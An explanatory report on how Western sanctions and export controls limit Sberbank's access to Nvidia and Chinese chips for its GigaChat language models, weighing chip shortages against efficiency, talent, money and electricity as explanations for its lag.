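# Sanctions on Sberbank and GigaChat's access to chips and computing power

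## What the sanctions forbid and what Sber had before them

Sber is the group of companies around Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is majority-owned by the Russian state. Over the past decade it has also become a technology business that develops software, provides cloud services and does AI research. GigaChat is its family of large language models, with a particular focus on Russian. Like ChatGPT, these models learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write and code. Sber opened GigaChat to its first testers in April 2023, a year after the United States and the United Kingdom froze the bank's assets.

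Training and running models of this kind takes a great deal of calculation, or compute, most of it done on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform very many simple operations at once. Training, which builds the model from data, can occupy hundreds or thousands of linked GPUs for weeks. Inference, which is running the finished model to answer users, needs more GPUs as more people use it. Most AI developers use GPUs designed by the American company Nvidia, and most AI code depends on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software for them. No Russian factory can make a comparable chip, so Sber has to buy abroad, and foreign laws affect who may sell to it.

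That law comes in two forms, and news reports tend to call both "sanctions". Blocking sanctions freeze a named party's assets and forbid most dealings with it, whatever they involve. Export controls require a licence to send specified goods, software and technology to a given country or buyer, whether or not the buyer is under sanctions. In the United States, the Treasury runs the blocking sanctions and the Department of Commerce runs the export controls. The European Union sets them out in separate regulations.

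### Sanctions on the bank

Sberbank had been under some American restrictions since September 2014, the year Russia annexed Crimea. The United States imposed harsher ones, on payments, on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The U.S. Treasury (2022) gave American banks 30 days to close all of Sberbank's correspondent accounts, which foreign banks use to make payments in dollars. From 26 March, American banks also had to reject any transaction involving Sberbank or its financial subsidiaries, 25 of which the Treasury named. The Treasury gave payments for technology as one example of transactions that would now fail. A companion directive barred Americans from dealing in new Sberbank shares or new debt with a maturity of more than 14 days.

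OFAC (2022), the Treasury's sanctions office, named Sberbank in the annex to its payments directive. The directive bound only financial institutions, so an American manufacturer could in principle still have sold the bank a server if the money reached the manufacturer by another route.

That gap closed on 6 April 2022, when the U.S. Treasury (2022) put Sberbank under full blocking sanctions. The sanctions froze everything the bank owned in the United States or that Americans held for it elsewhere. They also barred Americans from providing funds, goods or services to the bank, or receiving any from it, without a licence or exemption. The ban on goods and services matters for GigaChat because it covers GPUs, software subscriptions and rented computing time.

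The same order named 42 subsidiaries. Most are banks, insurers and investment vehicles, but several do computing work, including Sberbank Technologies (SberTech), which integrates IT systems, and Business Environment, which processes and hosts data. SberDevices, the unit for consumer devices and voice assistants, and SberCloud, the cloud unit, are not among the 42. They did not need to be, because the Treasury's ownership rule extends blocking to every entity in which Sberbank, alone or together with other blocked parties, directly or indirectly owns 50 percent or more. American suppliers therefore cannot deal with a Sber AI or cloud company while that ownership lasts. A research team inside the bank is blocked as part of the bank. Because the rule follows shareholdings, a unit that Sber sells or spins off can fall outside it until the Treasury names that unit.

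Britain froze Sberbank's assets alongside the American sanctions of 6 April, according to RMA's *New U.S. Sanctions Target Sberbank and Alfabank* (2022), a bulletin for bank risk managers published that week. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2022) also dates the British designation to April.

The European Union later removed Sberbank from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to send one another payment instructions. The removal was part of the sixth package of sanctions, which the European Commission (2022) announced on 3 June 2022, and it took effect on 14 June. Ukrinform's *EU removes three more Russian banks from SWIFT* reports that Sberbank said it was operating as usual and that the removal "does not change the situation" with international payments. This claim had some basis, because the American measures had already cut the bank off from dollars.

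The EU froze Sberbank's assets on 21 July 2022. The Council of the EU (2022) added a batch of names to the annex of Regulation 269/2014, the EU's list of frozen parties, and Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, announced that Sberbank was one of them, as Ukrinform's *EU expands sanctions against Russia, targeting additional 54 individuals, 10 entities* reported. European companies must freeze any funds or economic resources that a listed party owns or controls, and may not make any available to it, according to White & Case's *EU's 7th Package of Russia sanctions targets gold*. The control test is broader than the American half-share test, so an AI company in which Sber kept a small stake but had the final say over its decisions could fall under the EU freeze and outside the American one. National authorities could release funds so that the bank's counterparties could wind up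 contracts that predated the listing by 22 August 2023.

### Export controls on Russia as a whole

The American rules on exporting chips to Russia are separate from the listings of Sberbank, which do not mention chips. The rules also date from 24 February 2022, when the Department of Commerce began to require a licence for sending Russia any item in seven of the ten categories on its control list. The seven include electronics, computers and telecommunications, so the requirement covers GPUs and the servers that hold them. The department announced that it would refuse applications, with narrow exceptions.

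The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad. Controls on shipments from the United States alone would have covered few GPUs, because Nvidia designs its chips in California but the contract manufacturer TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and many customers receive them from elsewhere in Asia. Under the rule, an item made in a foreign factory is subject to American law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it relies on major equipment that is itself such a product. If the item is on the control list and the seller knows it is bound for Russia, the seller needs an American licence, whatever the seller's nationality. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American design software and production machines, so in practice the rule covers every advanced GPU, including one that a dealer in Dubai sells to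 a trading company in Moscow.

*Coping with Technology Sanctions in the Russian Financial Sector* (Prokopenko, 2023), a policy brief for the German Council on Foreign Relations, describes the rule as aimed mainly at Russia's defence industry. The rule also covers civilian goods with possible military uses, including the kinds of equipment that banks need. Prokopenko judged in 2023 that it had made systematic, large-scale purchases much harder, though purchases through third countries continued.

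On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100, then its main chip for AI training, or the forthcoming H100 to Russia or China. Nvidia disclosed this in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission at the end of the month. The requirement also covered complete systems containing either chip, and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both calculating speed and the speed of its connections to other chips, which lets thousands of GPUs work on one model. The government cited the risk of military use. The change was a serious blow to China but had little immediate effect on Russia, because Nvidia, according to the same filing, did not sell to customers there.

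European law reaches the same result more simply. *Sanctions Package Adopted 21 July 2022* (2022), from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, sets out the two relevant articles of Regulation 833/2014. Article 2 prohibits the sale, supply, transfer or export to Russia of dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. Article 2a does the same for goods and technology that might contribute to Russia's "military and technological enhancement". These bans cover all of Russia, whether or not the buyer is on a sanctions list. Asset freezes are a separate body of law. On 21 July 2022 the EU lengthened its list of controlled goods, as the EU diplomatic service's statement *Russia’s aggression against Ukraine* reports, and froze Sberbank's assets by a different act under a different regulation. In June 2022, as part of the sixth package, the Council of the EU added two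 other suppliers, the United Kingdom and South Korea, to the EU's register of partners with substantially equivalent export restrictions, the European Commission reported.

Removing Sberbank from the sanctions lists would not by itself reopen the supply of chips. If Washington, London and Brussels all delisted the bank, it could hold dollars again and pay foreign suppliers through ordinary channels, but a shipment of H100s to Moscow would still need a licence from the US Commerce Department, because that requirement depends on the chip and the destination. If Commerce dropped its controls on Russia while Sber remained sanctioned, American companies could sell GPUs to unsanctioned Russian firms but not to Sber. Delisting would help Sber in a smaller way, by making it cheaper and safer to pay for any hardware it can find in countries that apply no export controls of their own.

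### The Nvidia machines Sber already owned

The asset freeze and licensing rules could not disable hardware that had reached Russia before the invasion. Sber had already bought two large Nvidia systems by then. It named the first Christofari, after Nikolai Christofari, holder of the first Russian savings-bank passbook, and the second Christofari Neo.

| | Christofari | Christofari Neo |
|---|---|---|
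| Unveiled | November 2019 | November 2021 |
| GPU type | Nvidia V100 | Nvidia A100 (80 GB) |
| Number of GPUs | 1,200 | 792 |
| Measured speed (64-bit) | 6.67 petaflops | 11.95 petaflops |
| Theoretical peak for AI work (16-bit) | about 150 petaflops | about 250 petaflops |

The measured speeds come from the TOP500 list, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which Christofari entered in 29th place and Christofari Neo in 43rd. A petaflops is a million billion arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) per second. Christofari consists of 75 Nvidia DGX-2 servers with 16 GPUs each. Christofari Neo's count of 792 GPUs is an inference from the number of processor cores in its TOP500 entry, which matches 99 DGX A100 servers with eight GPUs each.

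The ranking understates how fast these machines are for AI. Its test uses 64-bit numbers, which physicists and engineers need, but language models train well on 16-bit numbers, which these GPUs process many times faster. The last row of the table gives the number of GPUs multiplied by Nvidia's peak 16-bit speed for each chip, which is 125 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflops) for a V100 and 312 for an A100. Training runs reach a good deal less than this peak, often under half. Neither chip has hardware for FP8, an 8-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the H100 to speed up training further.

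Just under 2,000 GPUs was a respectable number at the start of 2022. Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, on 992 A100s that year, so Christofari Neo alone was not far short of what a large Western company used for a big model. That total is small by 2026 standards, and the V100 is a 2017 design. Sber has disclosed little about what it has added since.

### Cloud, software and vendor support

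Developers who are short of chips often rent computing power, but American cloud companies have been barred from renting it to Sber since April 2022, because blocking sanctions forbid services as well as goods. On the day those sanctions were imposed, President Biden signed an executive order that let the Treasury ban categories of services to anyone in Russia, whether or not they were individually sanctioned. In June 2024 the Treasury used this power to ban IT consulting, as well as support and cloud services for business-management and design software, from 12 September 2024. The EU had prohibited the supply of similar software to Russian companies in December 2023. These two measures covered software for running offices and factories and had little direct effect on AI.

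European rules on AI came later. On 23 October 2025, the European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025) announced a ban on AI services among measures to block Russian access to advanced digital capabilities within the EU. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, since 25 November 2025 European companies may not provide the Russian government or Russian entities with access to AI models, to platforms for training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) and running them, or to high-performance computing, including computing on GPUs. This probably closed a gap for Sber, since the EU asset freeze refers to funds and economic resources and does not mention services as plainly as the American order does. The ban binds only European providers, so a cloud company in China or Central Asia can ignore it unless its own government objects.

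Many suppliers had left Russia long before any rule required it. Oracle, SAP, Cisco, IBM, Intel and AMD were among those that withdrew, and half of Russian companies lost technical support. Prokopenko estimates that about 85 percent of the software in the Russian financial sector was foreign, and says the situation was worse for hardware because Russian plants only assembled imported components. The Russian government also caused some of the IT problems at Russian banks that are blamed on Western sanctions. In October 2022 it banned banks from using foreign software, even where no domestic equivalent existed. By Prokopenko's figures, moving from Oracle's database software to a Russian system could cut performance by 30 to 50 percent.

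Losing support mostly makes an AI cluster harder to maintain. Nvidia sells its DGX servers with contracts that cover spare parts, updates and help from its engineers, and an owner without one has to find parts and fix faults alone. Software is less of a problem because CUDA still works on machines that already have it, and PyTorch, the toolkit researchers use to write most AI models, is free for anyone to download.

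Sber has responded by writing its own platforms. Herman Gref, the bank's chief executive, told President Putin in March 2023 that it employed 38,000 IT specialists. The work is still going on. On 16 October 2026 the bank announced that it had finished moving the systems that hold its retail-loan data from a foreign database to Platform V Pangolin DB, a product of SberTech, according to CNews' *«Сбер» перевёл обслуживание кредитных продуктов для розничных клиентов с зарубежного ПО* (2026). SberTech is the same Sberbank Technologies that the US Treasury named in April 2022, so the move was completed four and a half years after that listing, even though the bank has ample money and programmers. Sber's programmers can write a replacement for a foreign database, but they can't replace GPUs by writing software.

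### The position in December 2026

The EU has continued to tighten its sanctions. The European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), dated 23 July 2026, reports that the package brought the number of Russian banks under EU transaction bans to more than 100 and extended those bans to financial messaging. Sberbank had lost SWIFT and its European assets four years earlier, so any effect on Sber is more likely to be indirect, through the smaller banks that it or its suppliers might have used to move money. The package's new export bans cover items such as metal powders and jamming equipment. The EU also added 27 companies outside Russia, 14 of them in China and Hong Kong, to its list of companies that support Russia's military industry or help it evade sanctions.

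On 16 November, the Council of the EU's *Ukraine* (2026) announced further sanctions on 12 individuals and 101 entities in banking, finance and energy. On 25 November, its *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026) announced trade restrictions on 15 more Russian entities because of their links to the arms industry. EEAS's *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings* describes a much bigger round, covering almost 1,600 people and entities in that industry and its supply chains. Euronews' *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions package* (2026) reported on 23 November that another package, again with banks among its targets, had been proposed.

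On 11 June 2026 the US Treasury removed Sergei Maltsev, a former deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, from its sanctions list, according to RIA Novosti's *Минфин США исключил из санкционного списка экс-зампреда правления Сбербанка* (2026). His removal did not change the sanctions on the bank itself. As of early December, neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the European Union has announced a delisting of Sberbank or an easing of the controls on chips for Russia.

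The only sizeable standing exception is for nuclear energy. Also on 11 June, the Treasury extended a licence that lets sanctioned Russian banks, including Sberbank, handle payments for civil nuclear projects (Shafirko, *OFAC продлило лицензию санкционным банкам РФ на транзакции по атомной энергетике*). Sberbank needs this licence because it is under blocking sanctions. The extension expires on 18 December 2026 and does not cover computing equipment.

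## Three views on whether the sanctions hold GigaChat back

All sides, including Sber, agree that GigaChat trails the best American and Chinese models, but they disagree about why. Some analysts mainly blame chips, arguing that Sber cannot buy enough advanced GPUs and cannot make up for the shortage in other ways. Sber's executives concede the shortage but argue that good engineering makes up for much of it. Other observers think Russia would lag even if Nvidia could sell to it freely, because it is also short of money, researchers and electricity. Several of the people below combine parts of these views, and many have an interest in the answer.

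### Chips as the binding limit

A shortage is the binding limit on a model if relieving it alone would make the model noticeably better. One view is that chips are the binding limit on GigaChat. Developers have improved language models largely by training them with more compute, and the leading companies have increased that compute severalfold with each generation. A company with a fixed stock of GPUs therefore falls further behind every year, even if all its machines keep running.

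The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, published *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* (Urusov, 2023) 17 months after the invasion. Urusov argued that Russia was vulnerable because its chips were produced on foreign-made equipment, which the sanctions targeted. An expert with close ties to Sber's AI team later told RFE/RL (2025), a broadcaster funded by the US government, that Russia had once had a chance to become a world leader in image generation. Nvidia stopped supplying the country almost immediately after the invasion.

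Russia's imports of GPUs and other AI chips were 84 percent lower in 2024 than before the war, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of United Nations trade data. Analysts quote this figure more often than any other. It appears in *Putin wanted AI supremacy*, a December 2025 report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, from the summer of 2026, repeats the figure but cautions that it leaves out some shipments through third countries. The true fall is therefore probably smaller. The figure also covers Russia as a whole, and Sber has more money and better connections than most Russian buyers.

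Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive, told the Journal that Russia does not have enough GPUs even for its current needs. Analysts say Russian companies can buy some through China or Central Asia, but in his view "the crucial problem is buying them at scale". A few dozen servers from a middleman are enough to answer users' questions or train small models, but not to train a large one. Podorozhnyy left Russia in 2022 and now lives in London, so his knowledge is second-hand, though he still talks to AI specialists in Russia. An unnamed AI executive in Moscow agreed.

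Sber's own leaders have admitted a shortage several times. In 2023 Gref acknowledged that GPUs were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace. In December 2024 his first deputy, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters that Sber was trying to make up for a "shortage" of computing power with its scientists and engineers, according to StratNews Global's *Russia To Enhance AI Clout Despite Western Sanctions*. In a November 2025 interview, Reuters' *New AI club to bestow nuclear-like power, says Russian tech boss*, Vedyakhin said that Russia would struggle to match the leaders in computing, especially because of sanctions, and that the gap would probably grow. In May 2026 Gref said on state television that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, Reuters reported.

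These admissions deserve more weight than Sber's claims for its products, because a company selling an AI model gains little by telling customers that it is short of computers. But they also serve Sber's interests, since a shortage caused by foreigners excuses a weaker product and supports a request for state help. Neither man said how many GPUs Sber has or needs. Nearly every AI developer outside a handful of American and Chinese companies has less compute than the leaders, and most of them are not under sanctions.

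### Efficiency as a substitute

Vedyakhin has made the fullest case that Sber can work around the shortage. In 2024 he said that Russia would develop "smart" models like Meta's Llama rather than compete with the United States and China in building giant data centres. A year later he told Reuters that Russia achieves with skill what it cannot achieve with numbers. He also warned of "overheated hype" about infrastructure, saying that technology moves so fast that large investments may never pay off.

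Vedyakhin took the argument further in an interview that Reuters published on 3 June 2026 (Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*). He said that models had reached a "saturation point" in their number of parameters, the numerical weights that a model learns in training. He argued that users want a particular problem solved at a reasonable cost, and that a model that scores loan applications does not need to know rare dialects or recite poetry. The next step would therefore be compression, making a model smaller while keeping most of its ability.

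This argument has merit, because compression reduces the number of GPUs needed for inference. Developers can store each parameter with fewer digits, or train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. A bank with millions of customers can then put the GPUs it saves to other uses. But somebody has to train the large model before it can be compressed, so compression helps much less with building a better large model than the last one. Sber was also building large models itself, and seven months before the interview it released a preview of GigaChat Ultra, which has about 700 billion parameters.

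Vedyakhin's examples of efficient training also required a lot of computing power. Meta trained the largest Llama model of 2024 on more than 16,000 H100s, about 20 times as many GPUs as Christofari Neo contains. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a better example because it built a strong model, V3, under American export controls. But it still used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, each with about three times the peak 16-bit speed of Sber's A100s. It reduced its computing needs partly by training in FP8, which neither Christofari machine supports.

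In the June interview Vedyakhin also called CUDA one of the secrets of Nvidia's dominance. He said that all existing language models work with it and that any alternative chip would struggle to set a new standard. This supports the view that sanctions mainly cause expense and delay. Developers who switch to another maker's chips have to rewrite and retest code that already worked, which is possible but takes skilled programmers months. For the same reason, the Chinese chips Gref had been hoping for two weeks earlier would at first be less useful to Sber than their speed suggests.

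Most Russian developers get around the shortage by building on someone else's model. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) cites tests by the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe, which found that GigaChat was the only one of five leading Russian models not built on Qwen, from China's Alibaba. Yandex, Sber's main domestic rival, says in its documentation that starting from Qwen's trained weights cuts training time by an order of magnitude. For public services, healthcare and education, Vedyakhin wants original Russian models rather than "retrained foreign models". Some of Sber's need for computing power therefore comes from a policy of technological independence and would exist without sanctions.

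Support from outside Sber is weaker. In bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders*, Stanislav Yezhov, AI director at Astra Group, a Russian company that sells replacements for Western software, says Russian developers compensate for their limits by optimising algorithms. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, argued in 2026 that Russia's AI sector should have collapsed when Western technology companies left, but did not. It values the Russian AI market at $6.3 billion in 2025 and concludes that sanctions bring self-reliance. However, market size measures what customers spend, and GigaChat could sell well in a country that discourages foreign models even if it were far behind the best of them.

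Sber has a financial interest in arguing that large models are no longer worth building, because it sells small, cheap ones. In June 2026 Vedyakhin said that Sber would earn about 500 billion roubles from AI that year, according to Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Сбер на искусственном интеллекте в этом году заработает около 500 миллиардов рублей* (2026). He was also offering GigaChat to governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America that cannot afford to build their own models. He may still be right about large models, but American and Chinese companies that can buy more chips have kept buying them.

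### Sber's estimate of the gap

In December 2024 Vedyakhin said Russia was six to nine months behind the United States and China, according to the Ghanaian Times' *Russia will boost AI clout despite West's sanctions*. He gave the same estimate in November 2025. If both estimates were right, Sber fell no further behind the leaders for almost a year while its disadvantage in computing grew, which would be strong evidence for his case.

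His own comparisons do not fit the estimate very well. He told Reuters in 2025 that GigaChat Ultra Preview was on a par with "ChatGPT 5.0". OpenAI had released GPT-5 that August, so the lag would have been only three months. He compared the previous model, GigaChat 2 MAX, with "ChatGPT 4.0", which could mean GPT-4 or GPT-4o. GigaChat 2 MAX came out in March 2025, two years after GPT-4 and ten months after GPT-4o.

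Outsiders judged the gap to be wider. In December 2025 the best Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate models, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Podorozhnyy said Russia was "years behind". By June 2026 Vedyakhin was telling foreign buyers that a model from Sber would at first be slower than those of Anthropic, Grok or DeepSeek and "not as smart", but would match the buyers' values. The estimate of a six-to-nine-month lag was probably optimistic when he gave it, and there is little sign that it has become more accurate since. For it to hold today, the GigaChat versions that Sber unveiled on 26 November 2026 would have to match the best foreign models of February to May 2026.

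### Money, people and electricity

Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, gives chips only a small role in explaining Russia's weakness in AI. Kiselev, an economist writing for Carnegie, helped organise a Sber panel on technology at the St Petersburg economic forum in 2016. Loren Graham, a historian of Russian science at MIT, told his hosts that year that Russia was good at inventing things but bad at turning them into businesses, because it lacked strong property rights, independent courts and political competition. Kiselev thinks little has changed. He describes GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, above all for the state.

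Kiselev's best evidence is that research and development has taken roughly the same share of Russia's GDP since 2010, long before anyone restricted GPUs. He also points to Nebius, which the founder of Yandex set up in the Netherlands and which signed a multibillion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with computing power. He argues that a company in Russia could not have won that deal even without sanctions, because no global corporation would let Russian state agencies see its clients' data. But being in the Netherlands freed Nebius from both the sanctions and the Russian state, so its success cannot show which mattered more.

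The loss of researchers is easier to document. Russian officials have said that at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and did not return. Anna Fedosova, a founder of a software company in Prague who used to work in Russia, estimated in the Journal's report that 70 to 80 percent of the country's most talented AI workers have left, though this is her impression rather than a count. Vedyakhin acknowledged in 2024 that many developers had left but said that some were coming back. Their departure weakens his argument in particular, because a company that plans to make up for a lack of chips with skill needs skilled developers.

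Russian AI developers also have little money compared with American companies. bne IntelliNews puts their combined hardware budget at $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, compared with at least $635 billion in capital spending planned for 2026 by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The American total covers much besides AI, but even a small part of it would far exceed the Russian budget. Russian AI companies raised only about $30 million in venture capital in 2024. The lack of venture capital matters less to Sber, which can fund GigaChat from its banking profits.

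The Russian government's preferred explanation is now electricity. On 26 November 2026 President Putin told AI Journey, Sber's annual conference, that a "complex component base" and shortages of electricity and power grids were becoming bottlenecks in the technological race, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). Russian officials use "component base" for electronic parts, so the phrase almost certainly includes chips. In the Russian wording, given in state television's *Путин обозначил барьеры для развития ИИ* (Vesti, 2026), the remark begins with the giant computing centres now under construction. Putin was describing the worldwide race, so it would be a stretch to read his remark as an admission about Russia.

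A week earlier Putin had told an Asia-Pacific summit in China that access to energy gave Russia great potential in AI, as Kommersant's *Путин назвал Россию хорошим партнером для желающих развивать ИИ стран* (2026) reported. The two speeches are compatible, since a country can have plenty of gas and rivers but too few power lines where its data centres are. His purpose in China was to present Russia as a partner for countries that want to develop AI. In Moscow he was calling for massive new investment, and it is easier for a Russian president to blame power lines than to say that Western sanctions work.

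The grid problem is still real. Utilities in the Moscow region, where most Russian AI developers are, have been refusing to connect new data centres, bne IntelliNews reports. Russia's data centres have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, while a single xAI campus near Memphis already runs at 1.3 gigawatts. Vedyakhin has estimated that the Russian power sector needs 45 trillion roubles of investment over 16 years, mostly for generation.

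Sber would need far more chips before electricity became its main difficulty. By Nvidia's ratings, its two Christofari machines draw about 1.4 megawatts at full load. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, with several times as many GPUs as both machines combined, would draw about 13 megawatts before cooling, or roughly 1 percent of Russia's data-centre capacity. Finding a connection of that size near Moscow might take time, but it is much easier than finding 10,000 H100s.

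### Two questions of fact

We can't know how the last five years would have gone without the sanctions, but there is evidence on two narrower questions. One is whether Sber can still get chips. If it can buy modern GPUs by the thousand, late and at a markup, the sanctions mainly add delays and costs, and money, staff and grid connections may well matter more. If it can get only a few servers at a time, the shortage of chips limits GigaChat even if Russia fixes its other problems. Allen Maggard, an analyst at the research group C4ADS, says in Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own* that the restrictions are pushing Russia towards Chinese hardware, but Gref's talks in China in May were inconclusive.

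The other question is whether GigaChat's models show signs of a compute shortage. Sber has published some of them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, and their size and amount of training text give a rough estimate of the compute used to train them. If they used much less compute than rival models and performed correspondingly worse, that would suggest a lack of chips is holding GigaChat back. Good results from little compute would support Vedyakhin's view, while poor results from ample compute would suggest that the problem is Sber's people, data or management.

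## Whether Sber can still obtain advanced chips

Thousands of advanced Nvidia GPUs have reached Russia since Nvidia stopped selling there. The best-documented shipments went to two trading companies, and the reports do not establish whether any of those chips reached Sber. Sber has also looked for chips in China and bought a stake in a Russian chipmaker. Since November 2026, Russian companies have been able to seek permission to use data centres abroad. These other routes have produced less so far.

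### Nvidia servers through third countries

Intermediary imports are purchases of restricted goods through companies in third countries, without the maker's consent. The clearest example involves Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai. Bloomberg's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024) used records from two trade-tracking firms to show that Shreya had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to Russia. The same investigation, also published as *How Mumbai drugmaker is helping Putin get Nvidia AI chips* (Lin, Srivastava and colleagues, 2024), dates the shipments to between April and August 2024 and found specifications for 998 of the servers, which contained Nvidia H100s. The technology news site The Decoder values the whole trade at $300 million and identifies the buyers as two Russian trading companies.

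Each of these servers holds eight GPUs, so the 998 would have contained about 8,000 H100s, roughly four times as many GPUs as DeepSeek used to train V3. At Nvidia's peak 16-bit rating of 989 teraflops per chip, they would be about 20 times as fast as Sber's two Christofari machines combined. One supplier delivered at this scale in five months, so Podorozhnyy's remark that the crucial problem is buying at scale needs some qualification. The price wasn't prohibitive either. The servers averaged about $270,000 each, roughly what a Western customer would have paid that year, although the trading companies presumably added a margin before selling them on.

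The US Treasury sanctioned Shreya on 30 October 2024, three days after Bloomberg published its findings. It did so, according to *OFAC FAQ 1198* (2024), because Shreya had sent Russia hundreds of shipments of American-branded technology since 2023, including advanced servers for AI. But the Treasury valued these shipments at "tens of millions of dollars", far below Bloomberg's $300 million. At $270,000 each, even $100 million would have bought only about 370 servers, or 3,000 GPUs. The Treasury may have counted only what it could prove, or stopped counting before the largest deliveries. Bloomberg's figure is probably closer to the truth because it comes from itemised records, but the gap is large enough that 8,000 GPUs is best treated as an estimate.

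American officials sanctioned many other suppliers on the same day. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the State Department sanctioned more than 120 people and companies in several countries, including China, India, Malaysia, Thailand and Turkey. Shreya was still on the American sanctions list at the end of 2025, according to OFAC. But OFAC said that trade in medicines with Shreya could continue, and the Indian government considered the server exports legal, so a prosecution in India was unlikely. The United States also could not recover servers that had already arrived in Russia.

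Nobody outside Russia can say how many more chips arrived by similar routes. Russia has stopped publishing its overall customs data, according to the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2026), which tracks how well the export controls work. Researchers used to obtain records of individual transactions unofficially, but those have been incomplete since 2023. They now rely on what other countries report exporting to Russia, and governments under Western pressure to reduce this trade have a reason to hide it. KSE concludes that these totals are almost certainly too low. The same undercount probably affects the reported 84 percent fall in Russia's AI chip imports. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reported in May that American technology was still reaching Russia.

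The evidence that Sber was one of the final buyers is circumstantial. Sber is one of the few Russian companies with both the money for hundreds of such servers and a use for them, and GigaChat's technical documentation contains signs that Sber uses H100s. Any H100 in Russia must have come through an intermediary, because Nvidia began shipping the chip only after it had stopped selling there. But others wanted the hardware too. According to The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk*, an investigation into Western components in Russian data centres, government-affiliated bodies ordered more than half of the data centres built in Russia in 2024. That category could include Sber, but it also includes ministries and security agencies.

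### Chinese chips

A purchase from China would be simpler, since Sber could in principle deal directly with the manufacturer. Gref said in May 2026 that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, but he did not name one. Bryanski, who covered the remarks for Reuters, wrote that ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent and Alibaba were competing strongly for the most advanced Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 950. ByteDance alone had committed $5.6 billion to one version of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*.

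Huawei cannot easily increase production to meet this demand. Its chips are made by SMIC, a Chinese contract manufacturer, where many of the chips on each silicon wafer are faulty and a processor takes about eight months to make. An order placed in May 2026 that depended on new wafers would arrive in January 2027 at the earliest. Western export controls on China contribute to these problems, and so to Russia's wait, by keeping SMIC from buying the newest chipmaking machines.

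Sber would need only a small share of Huawei's output. Huawei's target for 2026 was 750,000 chips of the version ByteDance had ordered. A cluster of 10,000 would be very large by Russian standards but would take only 1.3 percent of that total. Huawei could probably spare that many if it wanted Sber as a customer, or if Beijing told it to. But much bigger Chinese customers want the same chips, and selling to them doesn't expose Huawei to American penalties for dealing with a blocked bank.

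The two versions of the Ascend 950 would help Sber with different tasks. The 950PR is for inference, particularly the first stage, in which the model processes a user's whole prompt at once. Tom's Hardware ranks it between Nvidia's H100 and the newer H200 for inference performance. The 950DT is for training. It has 144 gigabytes of memory and can move four terabytes of data in and out of it every second, which matters because a training chip spends much of its time fetching and storing numbers. In May, Tom's Hardware expected the 950DT to ship in the last quarter of 2026.

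If Sber wants to train its next large model on Chinese hardware, it needs the 950DT. Sber could still use the 950PR to serve GigaChat's users, which would let it move some of its Nvidia GPUs from inference to training. Gref spoke of using Chinese chips "for GigaChat", which could mean training or inference.

Code written for CUDA does not run on Ascend chips, which have their own programming software, CANN. Huawei supplies an adapter for PyTorch, so a model built only from common operations may need few changes. But large AI companies also write their own CUDA routines for the slowest parts of a model. Programmers would have to rewrite those routines for Ascend and check that the new versions give the same results, since small rounding differences can build up over a long training run. They would also have to replace the software that passes data between GPUs, and such software tends to fail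 in new ways when thousands of chips run together.

Chinese companies have had mixed results switching from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips, run into persistent faults and gone back to Nvidia for training, while keeping Huawei's chips for inference. Huawei did better that year, training a model of 718 billion parameters, about the size of GigaChat Ultra, on some 6,000 older Ascend chips. It had the engineers who designed the hardware, and Sber would need a lot of their help. Switching inference would probably take a good team a few months. Switching training could mean that Sber's models improve more slowly for a year than they would have on Nvidia chips.

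Sber may well have some Chinese chips, but there is no good evidence that it has enough to train a large model. Reuters' November report, carried by AsiaOne, cited one person with knowledge of Gref's talks in China, who called them inconclusive. That could mean that Huawei refused or offered too few chips, or that the two sides are still bargaining. Tom's Hardware writes that Sber's existing machines include "Chinese alternatives" alongside stockpiled Western GPUs, but it gives no model, quantity or source.

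### Computing power abroad

Sber could also use the chips remotely without moving them. Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) reports that Russia's rules on this changed after Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Yandex, Sber and the social media company VK in October 2026. Russian forces had earlier attacked data centres in Ukraine. *10% российских ЦОДов уйдут в резерв* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Yandex had to shut down its sites in Sasovo and Vladimir completely and lost part of a third in Kaluga. Yandex moved systems to other sites, but a shortage of spare computing capacity slowed the recovery.

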